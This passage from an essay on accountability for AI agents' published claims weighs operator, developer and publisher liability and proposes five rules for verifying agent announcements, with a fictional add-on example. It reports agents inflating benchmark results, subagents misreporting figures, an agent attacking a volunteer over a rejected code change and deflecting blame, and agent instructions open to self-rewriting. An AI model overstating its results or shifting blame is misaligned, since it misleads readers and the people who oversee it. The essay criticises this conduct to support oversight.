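| The agent | The source of the 36% was in its own proposal | Yes | Nothing it could keep or forfeit |

The operator bears the most blame. The Decoder reports that the operator switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent did. That left the operator as the only party able to see all of it.

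A publisher bears more responsibility for an agent's figures when it has editors who choose what to print. GitHub hosts whatever its users upload, but a trade magazine can ask for the test results before it reprints an agent's launch announcement. If it prints "36% faster" without asking, it is responsible for that claim as its own.

Blaming the agent leaves the injured person with nobody to claim compensation from, even though the agent had the best access to the evidence and apologised in the discussion and in another post. Shambaugh also points out that an agent of this kind is short-lived, editable and easy to copy, so a bad reputation doesn't restrain it as it would a person.

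The law has the same practical difficulty, because software owns nothing and can't pay damages. Advertising rules in countries such as the US and the UK expect a business to hold evidence for a factual claim before publishing it. A company whose agent announces a 96% success rate therefore needs to have the test results by then, even though the agent wrote the claim. Advertising rules may not apply to someone who runs an agent as a hobby and sells nothing. A false factual statement about a named person can still be defamatory, though an insult about the person's motives is usually harder to sue over.

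### Whether the operator should bear it all

There is a good case for holding the operator responsible for everything an agent publishes, because the operator chooses the goal, supplies the accounts and decides whether posts go out unread. The person harmed then doesn't have to work out which of several models wrote the sentence. Operators who expect to be held liable for false claims also have a reason to read posts before they go out.

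The agent argued against this in a comment that Shambaugh quotes. It claimed that an operator is unlike a boss, because a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate while an operator can only add a note to the agent's instructions. This is wrong, because an operator can also switch the agent off, take away its blog or require approval for each post. The agent also suggested that the operator was less to blame because they had urged restraint only after the incident, but the main complaint against the operator is the lack of any earlier restraint. The comment is muddled in other ways (the agent also claimed to have deployed itself), so it isn't much of a guide to what happened, but people will make the same excuse on behalf of their agents.

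A more serious difficulty is that nobody may be able to find the operator. Shambaugh writes that whoever deploys an agent is responsible in theory, but that in practice it's impossible to find out whose computer it runs on. Moltbook required only an unverified X account, and OpenClaw required nothing. This operator came forward voluntarily and stayed anonymous. If liability depends on operators coming forward, it will mostly reach the more conscientious ones. Shambaugh therefore wants not only liability for operators but also rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, which platforms would have to enforce.

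Operators also can't repair a model. No operator could have matched Anthropic's large cut in dishonest coding summaries by putting strict instructions in a personality file, and the cut helps every operator who uses the newer models. But at the newer rate of 4.6%, about one in every 20 such summaries an agent posts would still be expected to be dishonest.

This suggests some duties for developers. A company that sells a model for running agents could test how often the model's write-ups overstate what its logs record, and publish the rate, as some already do for coding. Makers of agent software could leave public posting off until the operator turns it on. By contrast, OpenClaw's default personality file included the line "This file is yours to evolve", which lets an agent rewrite the instructions meant to restrain it. Developers already have rules about what their models may write when asked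 to persuade, but an operator can't use those rules to check whether a particular benchmark was run.

Developer duties have limits too. Many agents run on open models that people have already downloaded and no company can recall. A developer also can't check a claim about Tollbridge's learners from the outside. Shambaugh reports that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such an attack when asked through their websites, so the companies may have done part of their job, but in a setting this operator didn't use.

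Responsibility is probably best divided so that the operator answers for each published claim and the developer answers for defects it knew about and left in. Both can be responsible for the same claim. What the operator could foresee also matters. Few people before February 2026 would have expected an agent to attack a volunteer over a rejected code change, but since Epoch's test, anyone who lets an agent announce its own results should expect it to overstate them.

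### A working rule for agents

An operator can avoid most of this with five conditions on anything an agent publishes about its own work:

1. Report only results that are in a log.
2. Link each result to its record.
3. Include the failures.
4. Say that an agent wrote the text, who runs it and what they stand to gain.
5. Have someone else approve it before it goes out.

No one has tested the five together. Each answers something that went wrong, or went right, in the cases above.

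The program that runs the test has to write the log, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it. If an agent types its own results into a file, a subagent's invented number looks the same as a measured one. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did well here by supplying code to reproduce every result in their papers, with a single script to run it all, although the files were badly organised.

Links matter because a figure can appear in a log and still belong to someone else. If *Two Hours of War* had linked the 36% to its source, readers who followed the link would have found the project's own benchmarks, including the 24%.

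Failures need to be in the text because agents can try things so cheaply. Suppose a worthless change has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement through luck. If an agent tries 20 worthless changes, the chance that at least one looks good is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

An announcement that mentions only the winner would report a real, logged, correctly linked result that means nothing. A reader who learns that there were 20 attempts can discount it. The figure is calculated as if the attempts were independent, and variations on one idea usually aren't, but readers still need the number of attempts. One sentence giving that number and the worst result is more useful than a page of caveats. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper in Kirgis and colleagues' test, found it so heavily hedged that it often hid what the agent had done.

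Disclosing that an AI wrote a text tells readers that nobody may have read it before it was published. People forget to disclose the AI's interest in the outcome as well. MJ Rathbun openly described itself as an AI agent, and its posts made clear that it wanted its code accepted, but they did not name anyone who would answer for them.

Approval is the condition most likely to become a formality. An operator who writes "Respond how you want" would probably approve anything, and an agent that works for 59 hours can produce more text than anyone cares to read. Requiring approval only for posts that report results or name a person helps, and routine code changes can go through the project's normal review. A second AI can check each number against its record, much as the main agent caught its subagents' five misreports. The person who approves should still open the records behind the main claim,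 and should not be the one who most wants the announcement to go out.

### One launch announcement

Suppose that Tollbridge Readers sets an agent to build a browser add-on that spots invented references. The add-on, called Plank, is as fictional as the charity. After a weekend the agent drafts this:

> Plank is a free add-on that catches 96% of invented references and beats rival tools. Hundreds of teachers already rely on it, and one says, "It has changed how my class reads." It was built in a weekend because nobody else would build it.

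The charity's treasurer, who had no part in the project, compares the draft with the log:

| Claim in the draft | What the log contains | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 96% of invented references | 48 of 50, on the references the agent used to adjust the add-on. On new ones, 29 of 40, with 12 of 60 genuine references wrongly flagged | Use the second test |
| Beats rival tools | One comparison with one tool, on ten fakes. The other tool caught nine and Plank eight | Report the result |
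| Hundreds of teachers rely on it | 212 downloads, 140 of them by the agent's own test machine | Give the other 72, and drop the teachers |
| The teacher's quotation | Nothing | Cut |
| Nobody else would build it | The log names a rival tool | Cut |

The 96% is the most instructive line. It's correctly calculated from a real test, and an agent that followed only the first two conditions could publish it. But the agent had adjusted the add-on through nine versions until one did well on those 50 references, so the result mainly shows that the add-on was fitted to the test. On references that weren't used for these adjustments, Plank caught 72.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged one in five genuine references.

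The agent's second draft reads:

> Plank is a free browser add-on that looks for invented references. An AI agent run by Tollbridge Readers built it, tested it and wrote this announcement. Tollbridge hopes Plank will attract funding for its classes. On 100 references it had not been tested on before, Plank caught 29 of 40 fakes and wrongly flagged 12 of 60 genuine references. This version scored best of nine on our practice set. In a small comparison on ten fakes, another free tool caught nine and Plank caught eight. Plank has had 72 downloads from outside the project. Our treasurer has checked these figures against the full test log, linked below, and approved this text.

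The announcement is less exciting, and some readers will download the other tool. But a teacher who tries Plank will know to look up anything it flags before accusing a pupil.

The treasurer can confirm from the log that the test took place, but not that it was fair. The agent wrote the 40 fake references itself, and it may have made them easier to catch than the ones pupils hand in. For a fair test, Tollbridge would have to get references from someone else, perhaps a librarian with a folder of real ones, and keep them from the agent until the add-on was finished.
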